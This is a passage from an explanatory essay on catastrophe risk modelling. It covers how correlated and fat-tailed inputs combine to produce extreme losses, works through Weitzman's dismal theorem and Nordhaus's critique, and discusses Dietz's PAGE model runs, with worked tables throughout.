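where E stands for an average and the covariance, Cov, is positive if the two tend to be high together. Suppose the probability is either 0.1% or 1.9% and the loss is either $1 trillion or $19 trillion, with even odds in each case. The averages are 1% and $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $100 billion if the two are independent. It is $181 billion if the high probability always goes with the high loss, and $19 billion if it always goes with the low one. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk for $4 billion is well worth buying at $181 billion but not at $19 billion, although the distribution of each input is the same throughout.

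There are several reasons to expect a positive relationship. A germ that spreads easily is more likely to start a pandemic and infects more people once one starts. Different kinds of damage can also share a cause. In *The Unholy Trinity*, Kousky and Cooke (2009) point out that flood and wind damage are often unrelated, since a river can rise on a calm day, but a severe hurricane brings both. They ranked Florida's monthly insurance claims for wind and flood by county from 2002 to 2006 and found that very high claims of both kinds tended to occur together. Hurricane Katrina also caused power cuts, toxic spills and fires that nobody could put out, and raised the cost of rebuilding.

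Errors in two inputs can be correlated even if nothing physical connects the inputs. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, notes that inputs may share data sources or expert judgments. An expert who overestimates the chance of a disaster may well overestimate its size too.

The probability and severity of a catastrophe can also be negatively correlated. Large nuclear arsenals may deter war but make any war that does break out far deadlier, and people who expect a severe loss have more reason to prevent it. Joint extremes would then be rarer than if probability and severity were independent.

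A single correlation isn't enough to determine how likely a joint extreme is, because dependence can fade or persist in the far tail. Upper tail dependence is the chance that one input exceeds a given percentile when the other does, in the limit as that percentile approaches 100. Kousky and Cooke describe a model in which two losses are independent once their common scale is known. Uncertainty about the scale alone makes the losses correlate and gives each a fat tail. The table compares a version of that model with a correlation of one third to two normally distributed inputs with a correlation of 0.5. It gives the calculated chance that the second input exceeds a percentile when the first does.

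| Percentile | Independent | Normal, correlation 0.5 | Shared unknown scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 5% | 24% | 23% |
| 99th | 1% | 13% | 18% |
| 99.9th | 0.1% | 5% | 15% |

At the 95th percentile, the two dependent pairs are almost alike. Further out, the chance for the normal pair falls towards zero, while the chance for the pair with a shared scale levels off at 12.5%. Although the normal pair has no tail dependence, its joint extremes at the 99.9th percentile are still about 50 times as frequent as those of independent inputs. An unknown scale is only one possible link between inputs. *On the optimal prediction of extreme events* (2026) notes that models in which a single fat-tailed factor multiplies several variables can produce every pattern of tail dependence.

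Weak dependence is easy to miss. When Kousky and Cooke compared flood claims in random pairs of US counties, the average correlation was only 0.04, and 91% of the pairs had correlations statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the correlation between the totals for two separate groups of 500 counties averaged 0.71. When losses are added up, as in a model's estimate of worldwide loss, the part they share accumulates while the unrelated parts tend to cancel.

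Dependence doesn't always change the answer much. In Iskandar's example, an inspector tests imported animals without knowing the probability of infection or the cost of an outbreak. The highest possible chance that the expected loss exceeds 3 million is 47.7% if those two inputs are independent, and 50.2% if nothing is known about their relationship. The difference is small partly because the evidence on each input is so thin that, even with independence, the chance could be anything from zero to nearly a half. A threshold with a chance near one half of being exceeded also isn't far out in the tail, where dependence would matter most.

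### How moderately high inputs compound

Many models multiply positive inputs that analysts describe with lognormal distributions. Take k independent inputs whose logarithms all have the same standard deviation, σ. Each can be written as

Xᵢ = mᵢ e^(σZᵢ),

where mᵢ is the median and Zᵢ is a standard normal variable. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the separate logarithms. Its standard deviation is σ√k, not σk, because high values of some inputs partly cancel low values of others.

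The 95th percentile of a normal variable lies 1.645 standard deviations above its middle. Setting every input there raises the logarithm of the product by 1.645σk. Divided by the product's own standard deviation, σ√k, this comes to 1.645√k standard deviations. The product is therefore at the percentile

Φ(1.645√k),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a percentile. The calculation also works backwards. For the product to reach its own 95th percentile, each input needs to be only 1.645/√k standard deviations above its middle.

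| Number of inputs | Product's percentile if every input is at its 95th | Percentile each input needs for the product to reach its 95th |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0 | 88 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 83 |
| 5 | 99.99 | 77 |

An extreme result may therefore require only three inputs at their 83rd percentiles, which most people would call high but not extreme. Bogen (1994) derived a rule of this kind in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* for risk assessors, who often multiply several cautious estimates and get a result far more cautious than any of them.

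The percentile shows how rare the stacked result is but not how large. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, therefore also used the ratio of the stacked result to the true value at the percentile chosen for each input. For k lognormal inputs with the same σ, each set at its 95th percentile, the ratio is e^(1.645σ(k−√k)). With three inputs, the stacked result is 8 times the product's true 95th percentile if σ is 1 but only 1.7 times if σ is 0.25, though it falls at the 99.8th percentile in both cases. Cullen also compared several published simulations and found that the compounding was dramatic in some and slight in others.

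When the product of two inputs with equal spread is extreme, usually one input is very high and the other raises the product somewhat further. Among cases in which the product exceeds its own 95th percentile, exactly one input exceeds its 95th percentile in about 70%, and both do in 5%. In the remaining 25% or so, neither does, but both are moderately high.

When one input has a much wider spread than the others, an extreme result depends less on the other inputs also being high. Suppose σ is 2 for one input and 0.5 for each of two others. When the product is at its 95th percentile, the widest input is typically at about its 94th and the others at about their 65th. How high each input typically is depends on its share of the total variance of the logarithms, σᵢ²/Σσ², which is 89% for the widest input here.

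Positive dependence makes a combination of several high inputs less unusual. If the logarithms of three inputs have pairwise correlations of 0.5, setting each input at its 95th percentile puts the product at about its 97.8th percentile, compared with the 99.8th if the inputs were independent. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would therefore underestimate the probability of a product at least this large by a factor of about ten.

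### Fat tails and Breiman's lemma

A single input can do nearly all the work if its extreme values become rare slowly enough. An input X has a fat tail if, for large x,

P(X > x) ≈ c x^(−α),

where c is a constant and α is the tail index. A lower index means a fatter tail. Doubling x divides the chance of exceeding it by 8 when α is 3, but only by 2.8 when α is 1.5. Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, compare the chance of a value more than three standard deviations above the mean. It is 0.13% for a normal distribution and 1.5% for a power law with an index of 3. They also report that a normal curve fitted to the damage from US hurricanes puts only 1% of storms above $31.1 billion, yet 3 of the 71 storms up to 2017 exceeded that amount.

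The average of X^m is infinite when m is at least the tail index α, so the variance is infinite at an index of 2 or below, and the mean is infinite at an index of 1 or below. A lognormal distribution is not fat-tailed in this sense, however wide it is, because its tail eventually falls faster than any power law and all its averages are finite.

Now multiply a fat-tailed input X by an independent input Y with a much lighter tail. Breiman's lemma, which *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) states in a standard form, requires the average of Y^m to be finite for some power m slightly above α. The product then has the same tail index as X, and

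P(XY > x) ≈ E[Y^α] × P(X > x).

The idea behind the proof is to fix Y first, as *Tail indices for AX+B recursion with triangular matrices* (2018) explains for a related result. If Y equals y, the product exceeds x when X exceeds x/y. The chance of that is c(x/y)^(−α), which is y^α times the chance that X alone exceeds x. Averaging y^α over all values of Y gives the factor E[Y^α]. The lighter input therefore multiplies the chance of an extreme product by this constant but doesn't change how quickly the chance falls as x grows.

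For example, let X have a minimum of 1 and a tail index of 1.5, so that P(X > x) = x^(−1.5). Let Y be lognormal with a median of 1 and a σ of 0.5. Then E[Y^1.5] is e^(1.5² × 0.5²/2), or 1.32.

| Product exceeds | Chance with Y fixed at its median | Chance with Y uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 0.10% | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 0.0032% | 0.0042% |

Uncertainty about Y raises the chance that the product exceeds each level by about a third. When the product exceeds 100, X is almost always beyond its 99th percentile. Y is typically near 1.45, its 77th percentile, however large the product becomes. Y is above its 95th percentile in fewer than one in five of these cases.

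Y still matters even though it lacks a fat tail. When the product is extreme, Y is typically at percentile Φ(ασ), which would be the 93rd if σ were 1. More extreme products would still come from larger values of X, but most would also involve a fairly high Y.

The lemma no longer applies if both inputs have power-law tails with the same index. For two independent inputs that each follow x^(−α) from a minimum of 1, the exact result is

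P(XY > x) = x^(−α)(1 + α ln x).

With an index of 1.5, the chance that the product exceeds 1,000 is 0.036%, which is 11 times the chance that one input alone exceeds 1,000. An extreme product is about as likely to come from two inputs of around 32 as from one near 1,000 and another near 1, if closeness is measured in ratios. Fat tails remove the need for several high inputs only when one tail is clearly fatter than the rest.

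The standard lemma also assumes that X and Y are independent. *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector and its applications* (2024) extends it to some dependent pairs and applies the result to insurance, where X is a net loss and Y is an uncertain discount factor. If very large losses tend to come with high values of Y, the lemma's constant factor can be too low.

### When a model adds its losses

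Some parts of a catastrophe model add terms instead of multiplying them, for example to total the losses from different regions or years. For a wide class of heavy-tailed distributions, when a sum of independent terms is very large, it is almost always because one term is very large. This is called the principle of a single big jump. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) expresses it in terms of probabilities: the sum and its largest term have nearly the same chance of exceeding a very high threshold.

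Suppose two independent losses each follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5 and a minimum of 1. The chance that their total exceeds 100 is about 0.2%, roughly twice the chance that a given loss exceeds 100 by itself. The chance that both exceed 50 is 0.0008%, about 250 times smaller. An analyst who looked for totals above 100 only among cases where both losses exceed 50 would miss nearly all of them.

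*The principle of a single big jump* includes lognormal as well as power-law distributions among those the principle covers. If a model adds two lognormal inputs, a sufficiently extreme total therefore comes from one of them, but if it multiplies the same inputs and their spreads are similar, an extreme result generally draws on both. This is because the logarithm of a product is the sum of its inputs' logarithms, and the logarithm of a lognormal input is normal, with a tail too thin for one big jump to dominate. For lognormal losses with a small spread, the principle applies only to totals so rare that they may not matter to a policy.

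### Raising an uncertain input to a power

A loss function often raises its main input to a power, and this fattens the tail. If X has a tail index of α, then X^N exceeds x when X exceeds x^(1/N), so

P(X^N > x) = P(X > x^(1/N)) ≈ c x^(−α/N).

Raising an input to the power N divides its tail index by N. If an input has an index of 3, its square has an index of 1.5 and a finite mean, while its fourth power has an index of 0.75 and an infinite mean.

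Real losses are finite, so a model needs an upper limit, and it matters a great deal whether the mean would be finite without one. Suppose X has a minimum of 1 and an index of 3, and any value above a cap counts as equal to the cap.

| Cap on X | Average of X² | Average of X⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 37 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 77 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 397 |

The average of X² hardly depends on the cap, but the average of X⁴ is nearly proportional to it. Because the cap lies where there is least evidence, a modeller who chooses a fourth power and a cap has in effect chosen the expected loss.

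Conte and Kelly cite studies that give climate sensitivity a tail index of 2. If losses were proportional to the square of sensitivity, their tail index would be 1, and the expected loss would be infinite even at the default damage exponent. In DICE, losses cannot exceed total output, so the expected loss stays finite. Ackerman and colleagues used a lognormal sensitivity distribution in their DICE grid, and any power of a lognormal input is also lognormal and has a finite mean.

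Raising an input to a power changes the size of extreme losses but not how often inputs are extreme together. Squaring an input leaves every case at the same percentile, so two independent inputs still exceed their 95th percentiles together in 0.25% of cases. Kousky and Cooke make the same point about roots, which thin a variable's tail without affecting its tail dependence with other variables.

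### How to tell which case a model falls under

As a rough guide, one extreme input is enough to produce an extreme result in a product of roughly lognormal inputs if its logarithm has most of the total variance of the inputs' logarithms. If some inputs have power-law tails, the relevant comparison is between their adjusted tail indices, where each index is divided by the power to which the model raises that input. One extreme input is enough when the lowest adjusted index is clearly below the others. When the lowest two are close, several inputs tend to contribute to the extreme result.

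Limits on the inputs can overturn this answer. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so one with a median of 1% can multiply the result by at most 100, and one with a median of 20% by at most 5. If the extreme result is 1,000 times the usual one, neither probability could produce it alone. A money loss can exceed its median by a much larger factor, so in the simplest models it is the more likely source of an extreme result.

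The following check works for any model that an analyst can run many times:

1. Choose the result that counts as extreme.
2. Vary one input at a time, with the others at their medians, and find the chance that it produces a result at least that extreme. Add these chances together.
3. Vary all the inputs at once, with whatever dependence the evidence supports, and find the chance of the same result.
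4. Divide the total from step 2 by the chance from step 3.

A ratio near 1 means one extreme input is usually enough, while a ratio near 0 means an extreme result usually requires several high inputs, though they may be only moderately high. One example has three independent lognormal inputs, each with a σ of 1, and defines an extreme result as at least 30 times the value with every input at its median. The chances of an extreme result when only one input varies at a time add up to 0.10%, while the chance with all three varying is 2.5%, so the ratio is 0.04. In the earlier example with a tail index of 1.5 and a lognormal Y, the figures are 0.30% and 0.40%, so the ratio is 0.75.

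The ratio is only as reliable as the tails the analyst assumes, and these can differ between models of the same problem. Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, ran three climate-economy models 100,000 times each and estimated the tail index of the harm from an extra ton of carbon dioxide. With the more reliable estimators, the index was above 6 in DICE and about 3.5 in PAGE. In FUND, it was mostly below 1 when future well-being had almost the same weight as present well-being, and above 2 on most of these estimators when the future was heavily discounted. The difference comes partly from the inputs, since PAGE draws its uncertain parameters from distributions with fixed upper limits, and partly from the equations. DICE takes losses as a share of consumption, while FUND subtracts them from consumption, which can leave people with almost nothing.

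Data can't always show whether a tail is fat, because the extreme cases that would reveal it have hardly ever happened. Conte and Kelly knew of no study that had tested whether the estimated distributions of climate sensitivity decline like a power law or faster. An analyst who can't tell a fat tail from a merely wide one should calculate the ratio under both assumptions, since the same model can need several high inputs to produce an extreme result under one assumption and only a single extreme input under the other.

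## Can one fat tail overwhelm the whole calculation?

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) began a proof from this difficulty of recognizing a fat tail. His result, the dismal theorem, is that the expected harm from a catastrophe can grow without limit even when only one number in the model is uncertain. This need not contradict the idea that extreme results need several extreme inputs, because the proof also requires losses that can take away almost everything people have and a utility function that treats such losses as unboundedly bad.

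### How limited data fatten a tail

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption today equals 1, and C is future consumption after all climate losses. Its logarithm follows

ln C = μ + sZ,

where μ is a known average, Z is a random shock with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and s is a scale that stretches the good and bad outcomes alike. In the climate case, s corresponds loosely to climate sensitivity.

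If people knew the scale s, and Z were normally distributed, terrible outcomes would be extremely rare. But they have to estimate s from their prior beliefs and n observations, which Weitzman interprets as the findings of n studies. He makes the prior probability of each scale proportional to s^(−k), so a higher k gives less weight to large scales. Averaging the normal curve over every scale that remains possible produces a Student t distribution. Far from the center, its density falls only as a power of the distance, with an exponent of n + k.

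The table gives the calculated chance of a result at least 3, 5 or 10 sample standard deviations below the average, with ten observations and k equal to 1.

| Distance below the average | Known scale | Scale estimated from ten observations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 150 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 3,700 |
| 10 | 1 in 10^23 | 1 in 1.3 million |

More data make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law after any finite number of observations. The same happens if Z has some other shape, even one with a firm lower limit, because no finite sample can rule out a very large s.

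Weitzman based his estimates of climate sensitivity, which Ackerman and colleagues also used, on 22 published studies. He then allowed for the greenhouse gases that warming may release from permafrost and other soils. Sensitivity equals 1.2/(1 − g), where g measures feedback, and one study estimated that these releases add 0.067 to g. That increase raises a sensitivity of 3 °C to only 3.6 °C, but it raises his 95th percentile from 7 °C to 11.5 °C and his 99th from 10 °C to 22.6 °C. He settled on a 5% chance that a doubling of greenhouse gases eventually causes more than 10 °C of warming and a 1% chance that it causes more than 20 °C. He described these estimates as wildly uncertain.

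### Where the integral diverges

Weitzman measures the stakes by a price, the amount of present consumption that people would give up for one sure extra unit in the future. The price is high if the future may be poor, since an extra unit is worth more to people who have little. With a risk aversion of θ, an extra unit is worth C^(−θ), or e^(−θy) if y stands for ln C. The price is the average of this value, multiplied by a discount factor β:

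price = β ∫ e^(−θy) f(y) dy,

where f is the probability density of y. For a normal distribution with a known scale, the integral gives a finite price of β exp(−θμ + θ²s²/2).

The Student t distribution gives a different result. Let μ be 0 and let x be the fall in log consumption, so that x = −y. For large x, the quantity inside the integral is proportional to

e^(θx) × x^(−(n+k)).

An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so this product rises without limit and the integral diverges. The table shows the calculation for θ = 2 and n + k = 11.

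| Future consumption as a share of today's | Value of an extra unit | Relative probability density | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 55 | 0.00049 | 0.027 |
| 0.67% | 22,000 | 2.0 × 10^−8 | 0.00045 |
| 0.0045% | 4.9 × 10^8 | 10^−11 | 0.0049 |
| 0.0000002% | 2.4 × 10^17 | 4.9 × 10^−15 | 1,150 |

The product falls at first and rises only when consumption is below 0.4% of today's level. For someone who now consumes $20,000 a year, the third row means 90 cents a year. The infinite price in this example therefore comes from consumption levels too low for anyone to survive.

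The turning point depends on how much people know. It comes at a consumption level of e^(−(n+k)/θ), which is 14% of today's if n + k is 4. When people know that little, rare bad outcomes begin to dominate the calculation at a consumption level people might still survive.

### A floor under consumption

Weitzman avoids the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die. He derives it from the value of a statistical life. If V is that value divided by a person's yearly consumption, then

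D = [1 + (θ − 1)V]^(−1/(θ−1)).

When θ is 2, D is 1/(1 + V) of today's consumption. Ordinary estimates put V at around 100, which makes D about 1%. But Weitzman is concerned with the end of civilization, or even of life on Earth, and thinks the appropriate V may be much higher. If V is 1,000, D is about 0.1%.

According to the theorem, for any n and k, the price of future consumption grows without limit as V does. For any fixed V, the price is finite and approaches the correct value as data accumulate. The theorem therefore shows that no amount of data makes the price insensitive to V when V may be very large, not that the price is infinite in practice.

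Weitzman gives an example with a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. At a V of 1,000 and a θ of 2, people would give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. His formulas imply that they would give up the share

qV/(1 + qV),

where q is the probability. At a V of 100 the share is 33%, and at 10,000 it is 98%. Multiplying V by ten has the same effect as multiplying q by ten. With a floor in place, the payment depends on a product of two uncertain numbers, as in the simplest cost-benefit models, and the fat tail affects only the probability.

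### The steep loss inside the theorem

A fat tail in temperature does not by itself imply a fat tail in ln C. Weitzman connects them by assuming that each further degree of warming removes the same proportion of remaining consumption. This loss function is much steeper than the one in DICE, which multiplies consumption by 1/(1 + aT²). He also suggests exp(−aT²) as a better choice than the DICE form. Those two functions are nearly the same below 5 °C, and he acknowledges that nobody can prove which is right at high temperatures.

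The following calculation shows how the tail and the loss function combine. It assumes a 95% chance that warming stays below 10 °C and causes no loss. The fat tail uses Weitzman's figures of a 5% chance of more than 10 °C and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. The thin tail falls like a bell curve, with the same 5% chance of more than 10 °C but a 1% chance of more than 12 °C. Both loss functions use the coefficient from DICE-2007. The calculation treats any warming above a cap as equal to the cap. The table gives the share of consumption that people with a risk aversion of 2 would give up to remove the risk.

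| Cap on warming | Thin tail, DICE loss | Thin tail, exponential loss | Fat tail, DICE loss | Fat tail, exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 1.7% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| 20 °C | 1.8% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| 30 °C | 1.8% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 9.3% |
| 40 °C | 1.8% | 2.2% | 4.4% | 23% |
| 50 °C | 1.8% | 2.2% | 4.8% | 65% |

With warming capped at 40 °C, the steeper loss function alone adds 0.4 percentage points and the fat tail alone adds 2.6, but together they add about 21. With a cap of 12 °C, neither makes much difference. The large payments come from warming of 30 °C or more, and there is no evidence about how likely such warming is or how much loss it would cause.

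Ackerman and colleagues' DICE runs had neither a power-law tail nor an exponential loss, which helps explain why their averages stayed stable.

In *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman's practical case for stronger climate policy also combines several conditions. He argues that expected harm becomes very large when the temperature distribution has a fat tail, losses respond strongly to high temperatures, and the discount rate may be close to zero. If people also learn too slowly to correct course, it becomes valuable to cut off the tail early. He accepts that some reasonable assumptions support the usual advice to tighten emission limits gradually, but not all equally reasonable ones do.

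### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus agrees that rare events can dominate a decision and proposes a way to check whether they do. Suppose planners are deciding how far from a fault to allow buildings. They first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of occurring each year and arrive at 100 meters. They then include ever rarer earthquakes. If the distance levels off, they have an answer, but if it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 meters, no best policy exists. Nordhaus calls this second case strong tail dominance. In the table above, it occurs only when a fat tail is combined with an exponential loss. With a fat tail and the DICE loss, the payment approaches a limit of about 9%, though very slowly.

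Nordhaus then looks for strong tail dominance in economic history. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a very low level c is proportional to c^b. The average value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite if θ is below b. Nordhaus collects data on falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He estimates b at 4.22 for the whole sample of disasters and at 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75, for falls of more than 70%. He concludes that the tail is not fat enough for the theorem to apply, because an exponent of 3 would require a risk aversion of at least 4.

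The margin is narrower than that. Nordhaus measured the exponent on the cumulative distribution, where the threshold for risk aversion equals the exponent. For the worst disasters, a risk aversion of 2.36 would therefore be enough for the tail to overwhelm the calculation. The evidence on these disasters is also thin, since the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. And a country whose economy collapses can still trade with others and receive aid, which would not be possible if every country collapsed at once.

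In Nordhaus's asteroid example, spending $10 trillion could deflect an asteroid that would otherwise reduce consumption to zero. The standard utility function with a θ above 1 treats zero consumption as infinitely bad, so society should spend the money even if the probability of a collision is 10^−1,000,000. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic. The example is a strong argument against treating any outcome as infinitely bad, but Weitzman's floor already prevents that. With a V of 1,000 and a probability of 10^−10, society would pay one ten-millionth of its consumption, or $10 million out of $100 trillion.

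Nordhaus also observes that the theorem doesn't model any policy. An infinite expected harm doesn't imply that a measure has an infinite benefit, because the measure may not change the worst outcomes. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they would do the same harm with or without a defense program, so they should not affect how much to spend on one.

### Which utility functions give a finite answer?

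Expected well-being is finite for every distribution of future consumption only if utility has a lower bound. The standard function lacks one when θ is 1 or more. When θ is between 0 and 1, utility at zero consumption is finite, but the marginal value of consumption there is still infinite. The price in Weitzman's theorem can then be infinite even though expected well-being is finite. The price is finite for every distribution only if the marginal value of consumption also has an upper limit.

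The utility function −e^(−2c) meets both requirements. At today's consumption, c = 1, its risk aversion is 2, as in the earlier examples. At zero consumption, utility is −1 and marginal utility is only 2. People with this function would give up 1.6% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of losing everything, compared with 33% or 83% under Weitzman's floor.

These people make the same choices about small risks today, so we can't tell from those choices which function is right. A bounded utility function makes the calculation finite, but the modeller still has to decide how bad the worst outcome is. For an event that would kill everyone, a payment of 1.6% probably reflects the convenience of the formula more than the value of survival.

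### Weitzman's answer

Nordhaus raised several of these objections in an earlier paper, and Weitzman (2009) responded in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He grants that Nordhaus is essentially correct that the theorem needs a combination of conditions, but disagrees about who bears the burden of proof. In his view, an economist who recommends gradual action also makes a strong assumption that nobody knows to be true, which is that the distribution of total harm has a thin tail after allowing for every uncertainty about the equations and inputs.

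This reduces several conditions to one, the thickness of the tail of total harm. The summary is useful, but total harm depends on climate sensitivity, the loss function, the utility function and the policy response. A single fat tail in total harm can therefore still require several unfavorable inputs.

Weitzman also argues that removing the infinity does not solve the underlying problem. A floor on consumption or a limit on temperature replaces the infinity with a finite number, but that number may be very large and may depend mainly on where the modeller sets the floor or limit. The table above supports him for temperature limits between 20 and 50 °C, but it supports Nordhaus if ice-core records justify a limit of about 12 °C.

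Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagree about how to combine the published studies. Nordhaus objects to averaging the 95th percentiles of partly independent studies, since their combined evidence would narrow the range. Weitzman replies that most of the studies use different models and methods, so they are not repeated measurements of the same thing. Even if accepting the objection lowered the estimated chance of a climate sensitivity above 6.4 °C from 5% to 2%, he would still find that chance disturbing.

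His argument about divided opinion is more general. If a policymaker thinks two economists are equally likely to be right, and one assumes a fat tail while the other assumes a thin one, the policy should lean toward the first, because the consequences of ignoring a real fat tail are much worse. In the table above, the exponential loss with a cap of 50 °C gives a payment of 2.2% with the thin tail and 65% with the fat tail. Someone who considers both tails equally likely should pay 48%, well above the midpoint of 34%. But the extra payment depends on the steep loss. With the DICE loss, the same person would pay about 3.3%, almost exactly midway between 1.8% and 4.8%.

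Nordhaus had suggested that society could wait to learn how severe warming will be and then change its policy. Weitzman doubts that there would be enough time. About 70% of the carbon dioxide that people add to the atmosphere remains after 10 years, 35% after a century and 20% after a thousand years. If people stopped emissions only after learning that warming was severe, most of their recent additions would still be in the atmosphere. How soon they could learn this is an empirical question outside his theorem, and he says no cost-benefit analysis had treated it formally.

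### What happened in the PAGE model

Dietz (2011), in *High impact, low probability?*, tested these ideas with the PAGE model. PAGE calculates the loss at a warming of T °C by multiplying the loss at 2.5 °C by (T/2.5)^N. Unlike the loss in DICE, this loss can exceed 100% of consumption. Dietz defends this by arguing that the loss includes damage to health and nature as well as to goods that people buy.

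Dietz compared two sets of assumptions. The thin-tailed set came from the Stern Review, with climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C and an exponent between 1 and 3. The fat-tailed set used a sensitivity curve fitted to a very large set of climate-model runs, with a most likely value of 2.6 °C and a 99th percentile of 14 °C. Its exponent was lognormal, with a most likely value of 1.7 and a 10% chance of exceeding 3. He chose that 10% arbitrarily, because there is almost no evidence on the exponent. He ran 1,000 draws for each set, under business as usual and with a policy to stabilize greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million.

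The table shows how often the worldwide loss reached a given share of consumption at some point before 2200.

| Loss as a share of consumption | Thin tails, business as usual | Fat tails, business as usual | Fat tails, stabilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.1% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 5.9% | 1.3% |

Under business as usual with fat tails, losses reached 100% in at least one of the model's eight regions in 14.4% of runs. Dietz changed the distributions of climate sensitivity and the exponent together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. But he also reports how often catastrophe occurred below certain values of each input. Combined with his fitted curve, those figures imply that worldwide losses reached 100% in 1% to 2% of runs with a sensitivity below 4.5 °C, about a sixth of those between 4.5 and 10 °C, and about two thirds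 of those above 10 °C. Worldwide losses also reached 100% in about a fifth of runs with an exponent above 3.

In PAGE, a very high climate sensitivity was often enough to cause a collapse without an extreme damage exponent, but in DICE no plausible sensitivity causes a collapse with the default exponent. This is partly because PAGE's losses don't level off as they approach total consumption.

Because some losses reached 100%, Dietz had to cap them just below that level to get a finite result. He found that small changes in the cap greatly changed the expected welfare cost. To show why, a simplified calculation takes his 5.9% and 1.3% probabilities, assumes that losses equal the cap in those cases and are zero otherwise, and uses a risk aversion of 2. The middle columns show the certain loss of consumption that would be as bad as the risk. The last column shows how many times higher the equivalent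 level of consumption is with stabilization.

| Cap on losses | Business as usual | Stabilization | Gain from stabilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 10% | 1.4 times |
| 99% | 85% | 56% | 3.0 times |
| 99.5% | 92% | 72% | 3.6 times |
| 99.9% | 98% | 93% | 4.3 times |

As the cap approaches 100%, the equivalent loss approaches everything people have, with or without the policy, but the proportional gain from the policy levels off at about 4.5, the ratio of the two probabilities. This illustrates Nordhaus's point that a recommendation can converge even if the expected harm doesn't. Stabilization would be worth a great deal at any cap of 99% or more, and the best estimate of its value would depend mostly on how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe.

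Dietz also found that the discount rate still matters as long as the cap is below 100%. Catastrophes in his runs were most likely between 2150 and 2200. A loss of well-being in 2175 counts for 84% of the same loss in 2000 at a discount rate of 0.1% a year, but only 7% at 1.5%, a difference of a factor of about 11. With a risk aversion of 2, raising the cap from 99% to 99.9% has a similarly large effect, multiplying the loss of well-being in a catastrophe by about 10.

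Dietz's 1,000 draws can't fully test Weitzman's theorem, because a finite sample can't cover an infinite tail. Weitzman warns that most Monte Carlo runs will miss the cases that matter and recommends sampling the worst ones more heavily. Dietz's runs do show that plausible distributions can make near-total losses fairly common in a standard model, which is a more limited result but more useful to a policymaker.

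### When one distribution decides the recommendation

A simple rule brings these results together. Suppose warming has a tail index of α and consumption is multiplied by 1/(1 + aT^N), as in DICE. At very high temperatures, the loss of well-being grows as T^(N(θ−1)) if θ is above 1. The expected loss of well-being is therefore finite only if

N(θ − 1) < α.

The benefit of reducing warming by a given percentage follows the same rule. Weitzman's probabilities, 5% for warming above 10 °C and 1% for warming above 20 °C, imply a tail index of about 2.3. Dietz's fitted curve for climate sensitivity happens to have the same index. The table applies the rule with this index and no upper limit on warming.

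| Risk aversion | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | finite | finite | finite |
| 2 | finite | infinite | infinite |
| 3 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

At a risk aversion of 2, the expected loss is finite with the default exponent in DICE but infinite with an exponent of 3. At a risk aversion of 3, the fat tail makes the expected loss infinite even with the default exponent. With Weitzman's exponential loss functions, any power-law tail makes it infinite if risk aversion is above 1.

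Whether the expected harm from an extra ton of carbon dioxide is finite also depends on a model's equations. Anthoff and Tol's estimates imply that it is finite in DICE and PAGE, but not always in FUND. An analyst could not have predicted this difference from the distribution of climate sensitivity alone.

An upper limit on warming or losses makes every entry in the table finite, but the tail can still matter. Its shape hardly affects the payment if the limit is low enough, as with the 12 °C maximum warming in the earlier calculation. But near-total losses dominate the expected harm if the limit allows them with a probability of several percent, as in Dietz's runs.

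The loss function can also change the recommendation when every input has a single known value. DICE multiplies consumption by a factor that depends on warming, so a richer society can partly make up for climate damage with other goods. Weitzman describes a version that subtracts the harm from well-being instead, which makes the damage harder to make up for. The recommended emission cuts are much larger in this version than in standard DICE.

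## How is a model tested for inputs that matter only in combination?

Ackerman, Dietz and Weitzman chose in advance which inputs to combine. An analyst who doesn't already suspect a particular combination has to search for one, and the 51 inputs in DICE-2007 form 1,275 pairs and 20,825 groups of three. Several methods can help, and a small invented model shows how they differ.

In this model, a loss has two parts. The first, Z, is ordinary variation that follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second is an extra loss of 5 that occurs only when two other inputs, A and B, are both above their 90th percentiles. The three inputs are independent, so the extra loss occurs in 1% of cases.

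### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test varies one input at a time while holding the others at central values. In the invented model, A and B would both appear irrelevant under this test, because changing A has no effect on the loss when B is at its median, and changing B has no effect when A is at its median.

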